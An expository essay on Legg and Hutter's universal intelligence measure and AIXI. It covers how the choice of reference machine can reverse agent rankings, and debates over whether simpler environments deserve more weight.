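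So a more sophisticated agent doesn't always do better. The table learner scores lower than random choice in two environments that short programs can describe, and which therefore have relatively large weights. It may still score higher overall, but showing this would require summing its gains and losses over the whole class, which nobody can do exactly. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

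### AIXI, the maximum

$\Upsilon(p)$ equals the agent's expected reward in a lottery that selects environment $t$ with probability $2^{-K(t)}$ and doesn't tell the agent which one it got. Since the weights sum to less than 1, the lottery sometimes selects no environment, and the agent earns nothing. Averaging over many environments is therefore the same as measuring performance in one mixture of them, as Legg and Hutter showed in 2006.

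*AIXI*, an uncomputable theoretical agent that Hutter designed, is by definition a policy that does best in this mixture. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far, gives each a probability based on its program length and how well it predicted that history, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent can have a higher universal intelligence. Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one has a proof, which is short because AIXI and the measure are built from the same mixture.

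An agent with the highest average reward doesn't necessarily do best in every environment. If an environment rewards only going up, starting from the first cycle, an agent that always goes up will do at least as well as AIXI, which may have to discover the rule first.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter also cited theorems that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can, and took these as evidence that a high-scoring agent is powerful. Leike and Hutter later weakened this evidence. They cite Laurent Orseau's result that AIXI does not eventually become optimal in all computable environments, and explain that it may explore too little and keep its initial bias forever. They also prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal* in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy dominates it. AIXI therefore shares this property with policies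 that never learn. AIXI still has the maximum score, though which policy counts as AIXI depends on the reference machine.

### Complexity and difficulty

Legg and Hutter's measure gives the most weight to the simplest environments, which may seem odd if intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity. They answer that a complex environment needn't be difficult. They describe an environment in which actions and observations are related in complex ways, but the reward is always the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. The program for this environment is long and its observations are hard to predict. But they call a problem difficult only if its simplest good solution is complex, and doing nothing is about the simplest solution possible.

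Legg and Hutter chose to weight each environment by its own complexity rather than by the complexity of a good solution. They argue that this is necessary if the test is to reward agents for using Occam's razor correctly. An agent that doesn't know its environment has to compare hypotheses about how that environment works, and under Occam's razor it should prefer the simpler one. Each hypothesis describes the whole environment, including parts that have no effect on the reward. A crude model that misses those parts may be just as useful for earning reward, but it is wrong about the environment.

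In their example, the choice has no effect on the ranking, because every agent gets the full reward and the environment adds the same small amount to every score. If the weights instead fell as difficulty rose, this environment would have one of the largest weights, even though all agents score the same in it. A drawback of weighting by complexity is that a high score doesn't show whether an agent can solve difficult problems, since an environment with a short program may be very hard or may give every agent the full reward.

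### Later variants

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards from −1 to 1, so an environment can punish as well as reward. They give every agent a *dual*, which acts as the original would if every reward had the opposite sign, and every environment a dual that flips its rewards. A dual agent in a dual environment earns exactly the negative of the original total. Suppose the reference machine also gives each environment the same complexity as its dual, which they arrange by starting every program with a keyword that says whether to flip the rewards. Then

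$$\Upsilon(\bar p) = -\Upsilon(p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the dual of $p$.

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its negative and must be zero. An agent that always presses the same button may do well in one environment, but it does equally badly in the dual, so the two results cancel. The random agent also scores zero. In the original measure, both agents can collect free rewards, and the score doesn't show how much of it comes from them. The symmetric version therefore gives the scale a meaningful zero point. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) extends the idea to weighted measures in general, and proves that if every self-dual agent scores zero, then every agent's dual scores the negative of what the agent scores.

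Agents can now have negative scores, and it isn't obvious what those mean. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test needs to know as much as someone who gets them all right. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the absolute value of the score could measure the ability to move reward consistently in either direction, while the signed score measures performance. They consider both measures valid.

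Other variants change the weights or drop the single score. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite class of environments with a finite list of tasks and hand-set weights, which brings back the general formula for a benchmark average. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an earlier paper by Alexander, compares agents with each other instead of giving each a number. One reason it gives is that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the original score, although nearly all environments are more complex. The original score does favor simple environments, but the 100-bit figure doesn't follow from its definition. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but can also nearly double the number of environments, so the more complex ones may matter together even if each has a tiny weight. Because the total weight is finite, environments above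 some level of complexity hardly count even together, but that level depends on the reference machine.

### The top of Google DeepMind's scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to describe how far machine intelligence could go. Its authors, who include Legg and Hutter, work mostly at Google DeepMind. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every area of human activity. The paper's example is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the endpoint of the scale, and real systems can only approach it.

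They call their use of the measure "not literal". They don't calculate a score for any system or say what score would count as AGI. They take from the measure the idea of a continuum, which lets them discuss the path from AGI to ASI without setting exact thresholds. They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison is between AIXI and a model's architecture and training method, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised method could still beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI is sure to do better only as the set of tasks broadens towards everything computable.

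This scale defines AGI and ASI by tasks that matter to people, but AIXI by all computable tasks weighted by program length. Genewein and colleagues recognise that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. They suggest one could limit the tasks to those of current or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A softer approach would keep every task but shift probability towards those of human interest.

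The upper end of the scale is secure because no agent can have higher universal intelligence than AIXI. Where humans fall on the scale is much less certain. In 2007, Legg and Hutter noted that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and they wondered whether people would score that much higher than some machine learning algorithms. If not, a system could make great progress on the tasks that define AGI and ASI while its universal intelligence barely changed.

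## How the reference machine can change the ranking

By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes each environment's $K$ by at most a constant $c$, but this bound only weakly constrains the ranking of agents because the ranking depends on the ratios between the environments' weights. If one environment's $K$ rises by $c$ bits and another's falls by $c$, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of $2^{2c}$.

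### Two environments and two machines

Suppose only two environments matter, and two agents earn these rewards in them:

| | $K$ on machine 1 | $K$ on machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment X | 3 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Environment Y | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, the weights of X and Y are 1/8 and 1/32, so A leads 0.119 to 0.066. On machine 2, they are 1/64 and 1/4, so B leads 0.230 to 0.064. The agents are the same and neither $K$ changed by more than 3 bits, but X went from counting four times as much as Y to counting a sixteenth as much.

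A simple condition shows when a lead is safe. Let $G$ be the weighted sum of A's advantages, over the environments where A does better, and $L$ the weighted sum of B's. At worst, a new machine divides $G$ by $2^c$ and multiplies $L$ by $2^c$, so the theorem guarantees A's lead only if

$$\frac{G}{L} > 2^{2c}.$$

In the example, $G/L$ is about 3.4 on machine 1, but with $c=3$ it would have to exceed 64. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, $G/L$ would have to exceed a 603-digit number.

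No change of reference machine could reverse the lead if $L$ were zero, but $L$ is never zero over all computable environments, because Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates another. If two policies, A and B, first act differently after some history, there is an environment that replays that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is B's, and 0 forever otherwise. The environment only has to store one history and one action, so it is computable even if neither policy is.

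Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. On a computable sequence of bits, the number of errors made by a predictor that uses the universal distribution is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine raises that limit by at most a constant. The predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes and can lose all its later rewards through one bad action.

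### Rigging the machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how easily someone can rig a machine. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the shortest program for that string on an ordinary machine is almost certainly about a million bits long. A second machine could print the string when its program is "0" and, when a program begins with "1", run the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is still universal, and the shortest program for any other string is at most one bit longer. But the random string now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2.

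Leike and Hutter do the same with a heaven-and-hell environment, in which one first action brings a reward of 1 forever and the other brings 0 forever. They discount later rewards and scale the total, so every score is between 0 and 1. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and spread the other 0.1% over all environments in the old proportions. A reference machine can produce these weights with a ten-bit header if an environment's weight counts all its programs and not just the shortest. Of the 1,024 possible headers, 1,023 start the heaven-and-hell environment and one runs the rest of the program on the old machine.

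Every environment still has a positive weight, so the measure is still formally universal. Yet an agent that starts with the right action scores more than 0.999, an agent that starts with the wrong one scores less than 0.001, and their later actions have little effect on the score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds that no deterministic policy scores between these two ranges, but a stochastic policy can. An agent that tosses a coin for its first action scores about a half.

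The same construction works against AIXI. AIXI has the highest score on its own machine, but the test's designer can make its first action the one that leads to hell. For any small $\varepsilon$, there is a machine on which this AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The choice of reference machine can also reverse the ranking of simple agents. In the alternating environment, the random agent earns 0.125 and Legg and Hutter's table learner earns about 0.09 at best. A seven-bit header can give that environment 127/128 of the weight. All the other environments together can then move the scores by less than 0.008, which is too little to close the gap, so the random agent ranks higher.

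A reference machine can also reduce the weight of a whole class of environments. Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* describes a machine that makes every environment with an odd-numbered first observation artificially complex. An agent that copies a strong agent when the first observation is even and a weak one when it is odd would then score almost as well as the strong agent.

### The indifference prior

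Leike and Hutter call a set of weights on environments a *prior*, because AIXI uses the weights as its initial probabilities. Their *indifference prior* makes every policy tie if only rewards in the agent's first $m$ steps count.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Each program on the new machine begins with $m$ extra bits, and the new machine runs the rest of the program on the old one. If the $k$-th extra bit is 1, the new machine reverses the agent's $k$-th action before passing it on. For $m=1$, every environment has an equally weighted counterpart with the two actions swapped, so it makes no difference which one the agent chooses. For longer lifetimes, all $2^m$ patterns of reversal have equal weight. Whatever the agent does, the old machine receives every possible sequence of actions with the same probability, so the agent's choices have no effect on its expected reward.

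Learning doesn't help, because knowing whether the machine reversed one action doesn't help the agent predict whether it will reverse the next. The result is close to a no-free-lunch theorem, although programs of different lengths still have different weights. Leike and Hutter accept that the machine is unnatural. The machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the proof fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

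### The dogmatic prior

The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI imitate any chosen computable policy, however bad. Leike and Hutter start with the mixture of all environments on an ordinary machine. They then define an environment that behaves exactly like this mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$.

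While AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and the original mixture produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so AIXI never gets evidence against the punishing environment. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI continues to give that environment a probability of about 99%. Deviating can therefore bring an expected reward of at most 0.0099, even if it would lead to a perfect outcome in the original mixture. As long as AIXI expects a reward of more than 0.01 from the policy, it follows the policy.

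In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing earns 1/2. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for the worse policy keeps following that policy, because it expects a penalty for deviating and never takes an action that would show this expectation to be wrong.

Two results about scores follow:

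- **AIXI can score close to the minimum.** Some agent earns the lowest possible score on the ordinary machine. A table of its first moves is a computable policy, and with a long enough table, discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. An AIXI whose prior is dogmatic about that table copies it, and so scores almost as badly on the ordinary machine.
- **Any computable policy can score close to the maximum.** On the dogmatic machine, AIXI has the maximum score by definition. Since it copies the chosen policy for as long as the rewards matter, that policy scores almost as much. The policy could be "do nothing".

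In the second result, the agent that does nothing comes first because the new weights lower its rivals' scores. Its own score need not be high. Leike's later version of the proof pairs every environment with a twin that punishes any departure from doing nothing, and gives the twins $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight. If doing nothing scored 0.2 on the old machine, it still scores exactly 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, any agent that makes a different first move now scores at most 0.01.

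Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Leike contrasts this with Hutter's earlier expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal.

### Small machines and short interpreters

These proofs use contrived machines, so an obvious response is to choose a natural one. Legg and Hutter had already suggested limiting the reference machine's size, for instance by its number of internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would have only a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also said that the order of their simple example agents did not depend much on which natural reference machine was used.

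This is plausible, and Leike and Hutter's theorems don't refute it. But Legg and Hutter give no proof, and the later experiments used only one machine. Counting states and symbols also requires first choosing a kind of computer, and that choice is still open.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009) argues that the measure needs some constraint on the reference machine to be unbiased. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) also adapts the measure to machines with a finite number of states and proves a no-free-lunch result for that version. The choice of constraint matters. Requiring all programs to be long would stop any single environment from taking most of the weight, but it would still allow the indifference machine, which makes every agent tie.

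Another possible constraint is that the new machine and a trusted one must each have a short interpreter for the other. Leike and Hutter calculate upper limits for their two machines, where $U$ is the ordinary machine, $\pi$ the chosen policy and $O(1)$ a fixed number of bits:

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ | $m$ |
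| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up |

A limit on these lengths can exclude the indifference prior, which needs a million-bit header for a lifetime of a million steps, and dogmas that take a long program to describe. But "do nothing" is a very short program, and with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run $U$. The heaven-and-hell machine needs ten. A limit strict enough to exclude these machines would also exclude nearly every pair of real programming languages. Leike and Hutter themselves object that someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

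Changing the reference machine can break some agents even if every program gives the same results as before. Leike considers AIXI*tl*, a computable approximation of AIXI that uses a program only after finding a proof that the program doesn't overstate its expected reward. He alters the machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and reports an impossibly high reward if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and every program runs as before. But the axioms then can't prove their own consistency, so AIXI*tl* can't approve any program and no longer works, although the ranking of policies stays the same because no $K$ has changed.

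### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller tried to derive the choice of machine from the machines themselves, reasoning that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The rigged machine imitates the ordinary one after reading a single "1", but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one.

He turned this into a random walk over machines. After reading one bit, a machine behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that one. A coin toss picks the bit, unless only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, in which case the walk takes that bit. If the walk settled into a *stationary distribution*, a fixed long-run share of time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. Averaging over machines in these proportions would then give every string a weight that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

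Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all machines. He constructed an infinite chain of universal machines, each of which leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A random walk that enters the chain may therefore never return. He compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

The walk does settle for some restricted sets of machines, but no such set is uniquely natural. If we rename the outputs in any set that works, so that each machine prints one string where it used to print another, the renamed machines imitate each other exactly as easily as the originals did. The new set therefore works just as well. In the two-environment example, swapping the names of X and Y on machine 1 exchanges their complexities, and B then leads by 0.122 to 0.053.

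Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. The argument is convincing for methods that use only how machines imitate each other, since renaming the strings leaves those relations unchanged. A method could avoid the ambiguity by also using what the strings stand for, but the weights would then no longer come from computation alone.

Leike prefers a criterion that needs no weights. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every environment of a class. AIXI doesn't satisfy any version of this, but an agent does satisfy one if it repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Performance over any finite number of steps doesn't affect whether an agent meets the criterion, so a finite test can't rank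 agents by it. The criterion also gives agents no reason to avoid traps, since every action is equally good once there is no way out.

### How much weight lies beyond 100 bits

Alexander also objected that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. Legg and Hutter assumed something similar when they suggested estimating the score by working through programs from short to long, because the short ones would contribute by far the most.

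The following example shows how much total weight the more complex environments can have. A universal machine runs programs beginning with "1" on an ordinary machine. A program beginning with "0" continues with a header that gives a length $l$, and then $l$ bits that pick out an environment by its position in the list. With a common code for whole numbers (the Elias delta code), the header for $l=128$ takes 14 bits, so each program with that header is 143 bits long and has a weight of $2^{-143}$. There are $2^{128}$ of these programs, so their total weight is $2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000.

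That total is for one length, and under this code all lengths of 128 or more together receive 1/8 of the probability after the opening "0", or 1/16 of the whole. Hardly any of these environments can have a program of 100 bits or fewer, because there are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs that short. So on this machine, at least 6% of the weight goes to environments whose shortest program is longer than 100 bits, which is enough to decide the ranking of two agents with similar scores on simpler environments.

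The general pattern comes from a standard counting theorem for prefix-free programs. Up to a constant factor, $2^{n-K(n)}$ objects have a complexity of at most $n$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $n$. The environments with complexities close to $n$ therefore have a total weight of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n=1{,}000$, each of these environments has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, but their total weight is roughly $2^{-K(1{,}000)}$, and $K(1{,}000)$ may be only a few dozen bits.

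Every machine has some cutoff above which less than 1% of the weight remains, but no program can calculate a valid cutoff for every percentage. Suppose one could. Then a short program containing $n$ could compute the cutoff that leaves less than $2^{-n}$ of the weight, and read in slightly more bits than the cutoff to pick out an environment. Almost all the environments it can reach lie above the cutoff. Their total weight is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, which for large $n$ is far more than the $2^{-n}$ the cutoff allows, because describing $n$ takes only a little more than $\log_2 n$ bits.

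The figure of 100 bits therefore has no special status. On the heaven-and-hell machine, one very simple environment has almost all the weight. On the indifference machine for a lifetime of 100 steps, every environment has a complexity above 100 bits, so none of the score comes from environments at or below that figure.

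## Whether simple environments should count for more

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, so that each environment had a definite complexity $K$, the weight $2^{-K}$ would still need a reason. Most of the reasons in the literature concern learning. They explain why an agent that doesn't know its environment should start with more confidence in simple hypotheses. They don't by themselves show that a tester should give more credit for success in simple environments. The weights in a score, unlike an agent's initial confidence, are not revised as evidence comes in.

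### What an infinite list requires

A score can't give equal weight to every environment on an infinite list, as Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) also note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. If the total weight is finite, only finitely many environments can have a weight above one in a million, so any environment more complex than all of these has a weight of one in a million or less. The same holds for any other threshold, so in the long run the weights have to shrink as complexity grows.

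This leaves a tester free to give no weight to any environment simpler than 1,000 bits. It also has little to do with simplicity, because however the tester ordered the infinite list of environments, those far enough down it would have tiny weights.

### Rewarding a good guess

Legg and Hutter want a test to reward the correct use of Occam's razor. Their example is a common type of intelligence test question, in which people have to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, because the $k$-th number is $2k$. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, and the test counts this as correct. Legg and Hutter conclude that using the razor well is part of intelligence.

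The reward can only come on average, because a good guess sometimes fails. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. He hands over the note after a "Yes" and keeps it after a "No". By the 13th note, an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes" every time, but a "Yes" to the 13th note gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

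A weighted test rewards the intelligent player if the games where the pattern continues outweigh the games where it breaks. A split of 51 to 49 would be enough, so the argument doesn't require weights of $2^{-K}$. The argument also assumes that preferring simplicity is right. A tester who put more weight on sequences that continue with 58 would reward the opposite preference just as reliably.

### Solomonoff's error bound

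Solomonoff's theory of prediction seems to show that the preference is right. A predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and gives a probability for each next bit. Its *log loss* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits and certainty costs nothing. Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture of all the hypotheses a computer can represent. If hypothesis $i$ has initial weight $w(i)$ and gives the sequence $x$ the probability $\mu_i(x)$, the mixture gives it

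$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x).$$

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w(i)$ bits, however long the sequence gets. With weights of $2^{-K}$, the excess is at most $K$ bits. Suppose the correct hypothesis has a complexity of 100 bits and predicts every bit with certainty. The mixture's total loss is then at most 100 bits. Each time the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times.

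This strong guarantee doesn't depend on giving simpler hypotheses more weight. In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) presents the bound for any positive weights. A predictor that started with a weight of 1/8 on the correct hypothesis would lose at most 3 bits, even if that hypothesis were extremely complex. The predictor eventually succeeds because it includes every computable hypothesis, and Sterkenburg finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds to this.

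The bound is even less relevant to scoring. It holds for each computable sequence separately, so it gives no reason to care more about one sequence than another. The learner's initial weights also stop mattering as it sees more data, whereas an environment with a weight of $2^{-100}$ in a score keeps that weight. If the correct hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and its rivals give each bit a probability of 1/2, its weight relative to theirs doubles with every bit, so 100 bits are enough to offset an initial relative weight of $2^{-100}$.

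Another problem is that no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it and always output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2, producing a computable sequence on which the predictor loses at least one bit at every step. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects to using computable approximations instead, because different approximations don't always converge with one another. The method is therefore either not universal or not usable. This is a more serious problem for a rule for learning than for a weight for scoring, since Legg and Hutter never required their definition to be computable.

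### Free lunches under the universal distribution

The no-free-lunch theorem says that all search methods get the same average score if every problem has the same weight, so a useful score needs weights that prevent this tie. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, checked whether weights of $2^{-K}$ prevent it. They used Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint's result that all methods tie exactly when functions with the same values in a different order have equal weight.

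Suppose a function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program describes the function however many points there are. With a million points, at least one of the other positions takes about 19 bits or more to describe. With enough points, the functions for these two positions have different weights, so some methods do better than others on average. Everitt and colleagues call this a free lunch, and prove that it also exists when performance is measured by how many points a method must check to find the maximum.

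Giving simple functions more weight may give the best search methods only a small advantage. A function that is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else is hard to search, because each look that misses rules out only that point. With a million points, every method needs about 500,000 looks on average if the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere. Yet these functions are simple, since the position of the 1 takes only about 20 bits to describe, whereas a typical function with values 0 and 1 takes about a million. The universal distribution gives these functions together at least some fixed share of its weight, however large the search space. If that share were 1 in 1,000, even the best method would need at least 500 looks on average, and ten times as many if there were ten times as many points.

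A second proof applies to computable methods. A short program can simulate the method on every possible function and pick one on which it finds the maximum last. This bad function is only slightly more complex than the method, which limits how small its weight can be. For a method of 100 bits, the weight is still only about $2^{-100}$. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues warn against reading the result too pessimistically, and their results allow large differences between methods.

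The result shows that weighting by $2^{-K}$ can give search methods different scores, which equal weights can't. But almost any unequal weights can do the same, including ones that favour complex functions, as long as they differ between some rearrangements of the same values.

### Whether real data are simple

A better argument for giving simple environments more weight would be that the problems we actually face are mostly simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) present evidence for this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets well below the size that random labels would need. They also turned tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images, and networks designed for vision still learned to classify the data well.

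Language models also seem to be biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from small arithmetic expressions, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest expression that generates it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced simple sequences more often than complex ones.

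They connect this to a bound on how much worse a rule can do on new data than on its training data. With probability $1-\delta$, the error rate rises by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $K$ is the rule's complexity and $n$ the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, the limit is about 8 percentage points for a rule of 1,000 bits and 26 for one of 10,000. As with Solomonoff's bound, other weights chosen in advance give a similar guarantee, with $K\ln 2$ replaced by minus the natural logarithm of the rule's weight.

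This is good evidence that a learner that prefers simplicity will do well on the kinds of data people collect, but much weaker evidence for weighting tasks by $2^{-K}$. If a dataset's million bits of labels compress to half that, they are far from random, but their weight is still only about $2^{-500{,}000}$. The exponential decline in the GPT-3 experiment is in the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't show how often simple and complex tasks come up.

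### Dominitz and Manski's objection

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised 2026), they write that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also call the word "simplicity" vague and ask why a scientist should choose one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. They add that nature contains both simplicity and complexity, as elementary particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies.

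Some of these objections don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure. Kolmogorov complexity has an exact definition once people agree on a reference machine, and AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor don't choose a single hypothesis. The point about nature isn't decisive, since a short program can produce intricate results. But the central objection remains, and there are two main attempts to answer it.

Everitt and colleagues argue that if some unknown program generated the problem, it is natural to treat all programs alike. Feeding random coin flips to the reference machine then produces the universal distribution, up to a constant factor. But one could equally treat all functions alike, and then the no-free-lunch theorem applies again. Not knowing which problem we face gives us no reason to prefer either choice. Simple outcomes may also be rare if the process that generates them is more limited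 than a universal machine. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) concludes that such cases somewhat weaken the argument for simpler hypotheses but don't remove it.

The other attempt, *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), offers a proof that Occam's razor is correct. It assumes that every computable universe exists in one multiverse and that our place in the multiverse is random. Under these assumptions, the simplest theory that fits our observations is the most likely to predict correctly. The paper notes that nobody can disprove the multiverse assumption if our universe is computable, but that gives no reason to believe it. Someone who doubts that simple universes are more likely can also doubt that our place in the multiverse is random.

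### Simplicity as a means to reliable learning

One can also defend Occam's razor without claiming that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, considers a learner that chooses from a class of rules, such as rules for sorting images into cats and non-cats. If the class can fit any labels, a rule's good fit to past examples is no evidence that it will fit new ones. With a limited class, low error on a large sample probably means low error on new examples from the same source.

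The relevant measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label a number "yes" if it is above $t$ and "no" otherwise has a VC dimension of 1. Changing $t$ can give any single number either label, but no choice of $t$ labels 3 "yes" and 5 "no", and every other pair has the same restriction. Rules based on the curve $\sin(\alpha x)$ also have a single adjustable number, but their VC dimension is infinite, because varying $\alpha$ can label arbitrarily large sets of examples in every possible way. Sterkenburg's 2026 sequel extends the argument to methods that give up some fit in exchange for simplicity.

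The guarantee is relative to the class, so a learner with a small class will probably find nearly the best rule in it, but that rule may be poor. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that the theory gives no guidance on which class to choose. Sterkenburg accepts this and leaves the choice to prior knowledge. Dominitz and Manski cite Sterkenburg's argument with approval because it doesn't assume that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

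The argument from VC dimension is probably the most secure defence of Occam's razor discussed here, but it doesn't support weighting environments by $2^{-K}$. Simplicity in this sense is a property of a class of rules, not of a single rule. For example, a class of ten rules, each a million bits long, has a small VC dimension and so a strong guarantee. The argument is also about which rules a learner should consider, whereas a tester is deciding how to weight environments.

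### Running time and the Speed Prior

Even someone who accepts that simple environments should count for more can object to measuring simplicity by length alone. A short program may take an enormous time to produce each observation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Speed Prior* instead gives high probability to environments that a computer can generate quickly. Schaul and colleagues suggest restating universal intelligence with it, or adding running time to the complexity of an environment:

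$$\text{complexity} = \text{length in bits} + \log_2(\text{running time}).$$

If an environment's complexity is its program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, doubling the running time halves the environment's weight, just as adding one bit to the program does. Suppose environment X has a 50-bit program that runs for $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, and Y has a 70-bit program that runs for $2^{10}$ steps. By length alone, X counts about a million times as much as Y. With running time included, X has a complexity of 90 and Y has a complexity of 80, so Y counts 1,024 times as much as X.

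Schaul and colleagues make the change because nobody can test a system in an environment that takes too long to run. They acknowledge that many other trade-offs between length and time are possible. A tester who gave running time twice the importance would add $2\log_2$ of it instead, and the arguments for preferring simplicity don't determine which trade-off is right.

### How fast the weights have to fall

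Suppose the tester decides that weights should depend only on $K$ and fall by the same factor with every extra bit. The list of environments is infinite, and their number almost doubles with each bit, so halving is the slowest fixed rate that gives a finite sum. If the weights fell more slowly, for example as $2^{-K/2}$, the environments near 1,000 bits would have a total weight of more than $2^{400}$, and the totals would keep growing as $K$ increased. A tester who wants complex environments to count as much as possible therefore has a reason to choose $2^{-K}$ over faster rates.

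Faster rates also give finite sums, though, and they can change the ranking. Suppose agents A and B score differently in only nine environments. A scores 0.4 more in one 10-bit environment, and B scores 0.4 more in each of eight 12-bit environments. With weights of $2^{-K}$, each 12-bit environment counts a quarter as much as the 10-bit one, so B's total advantage is twice A's. With weights of $4^{-K}$, each counts a sixteenth as much, so A's advantage is twice B's.

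The universal distribution guarantees every environment at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any given computable distribution would give it, but this does not settle the matter either. A predictor using the universal distribution loses at most a fixed number of extra bits over an unlimited future, which is a small loss given that it doesn't need to know the right distribution. When agents are scored, however, the same fraction can change which one ranks first. Both $2^{-K}$ and $4^{-K}$ favour simple environments, so a tester needs a reason beyond Occam's razor to prefer one of them.

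## Tests that approximate the universal measure

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, but researchers have built several tests that try to approximate it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, name three features of Legg and Hutter's formula that a real test has to replace: its infinitely many environments, the unlimited time each one can run, and its weights based on $K$, which no program can compute.

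A test can easily remove the infinities by sampling environments and running each for a fixed number of steps, called an *episode*. $K$ is harder to remove. Some testers add the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, as Schaul and colleagues suggest. A string's *Levin complexity*, written $Kt$, is the lowest such total among all programs that print it.

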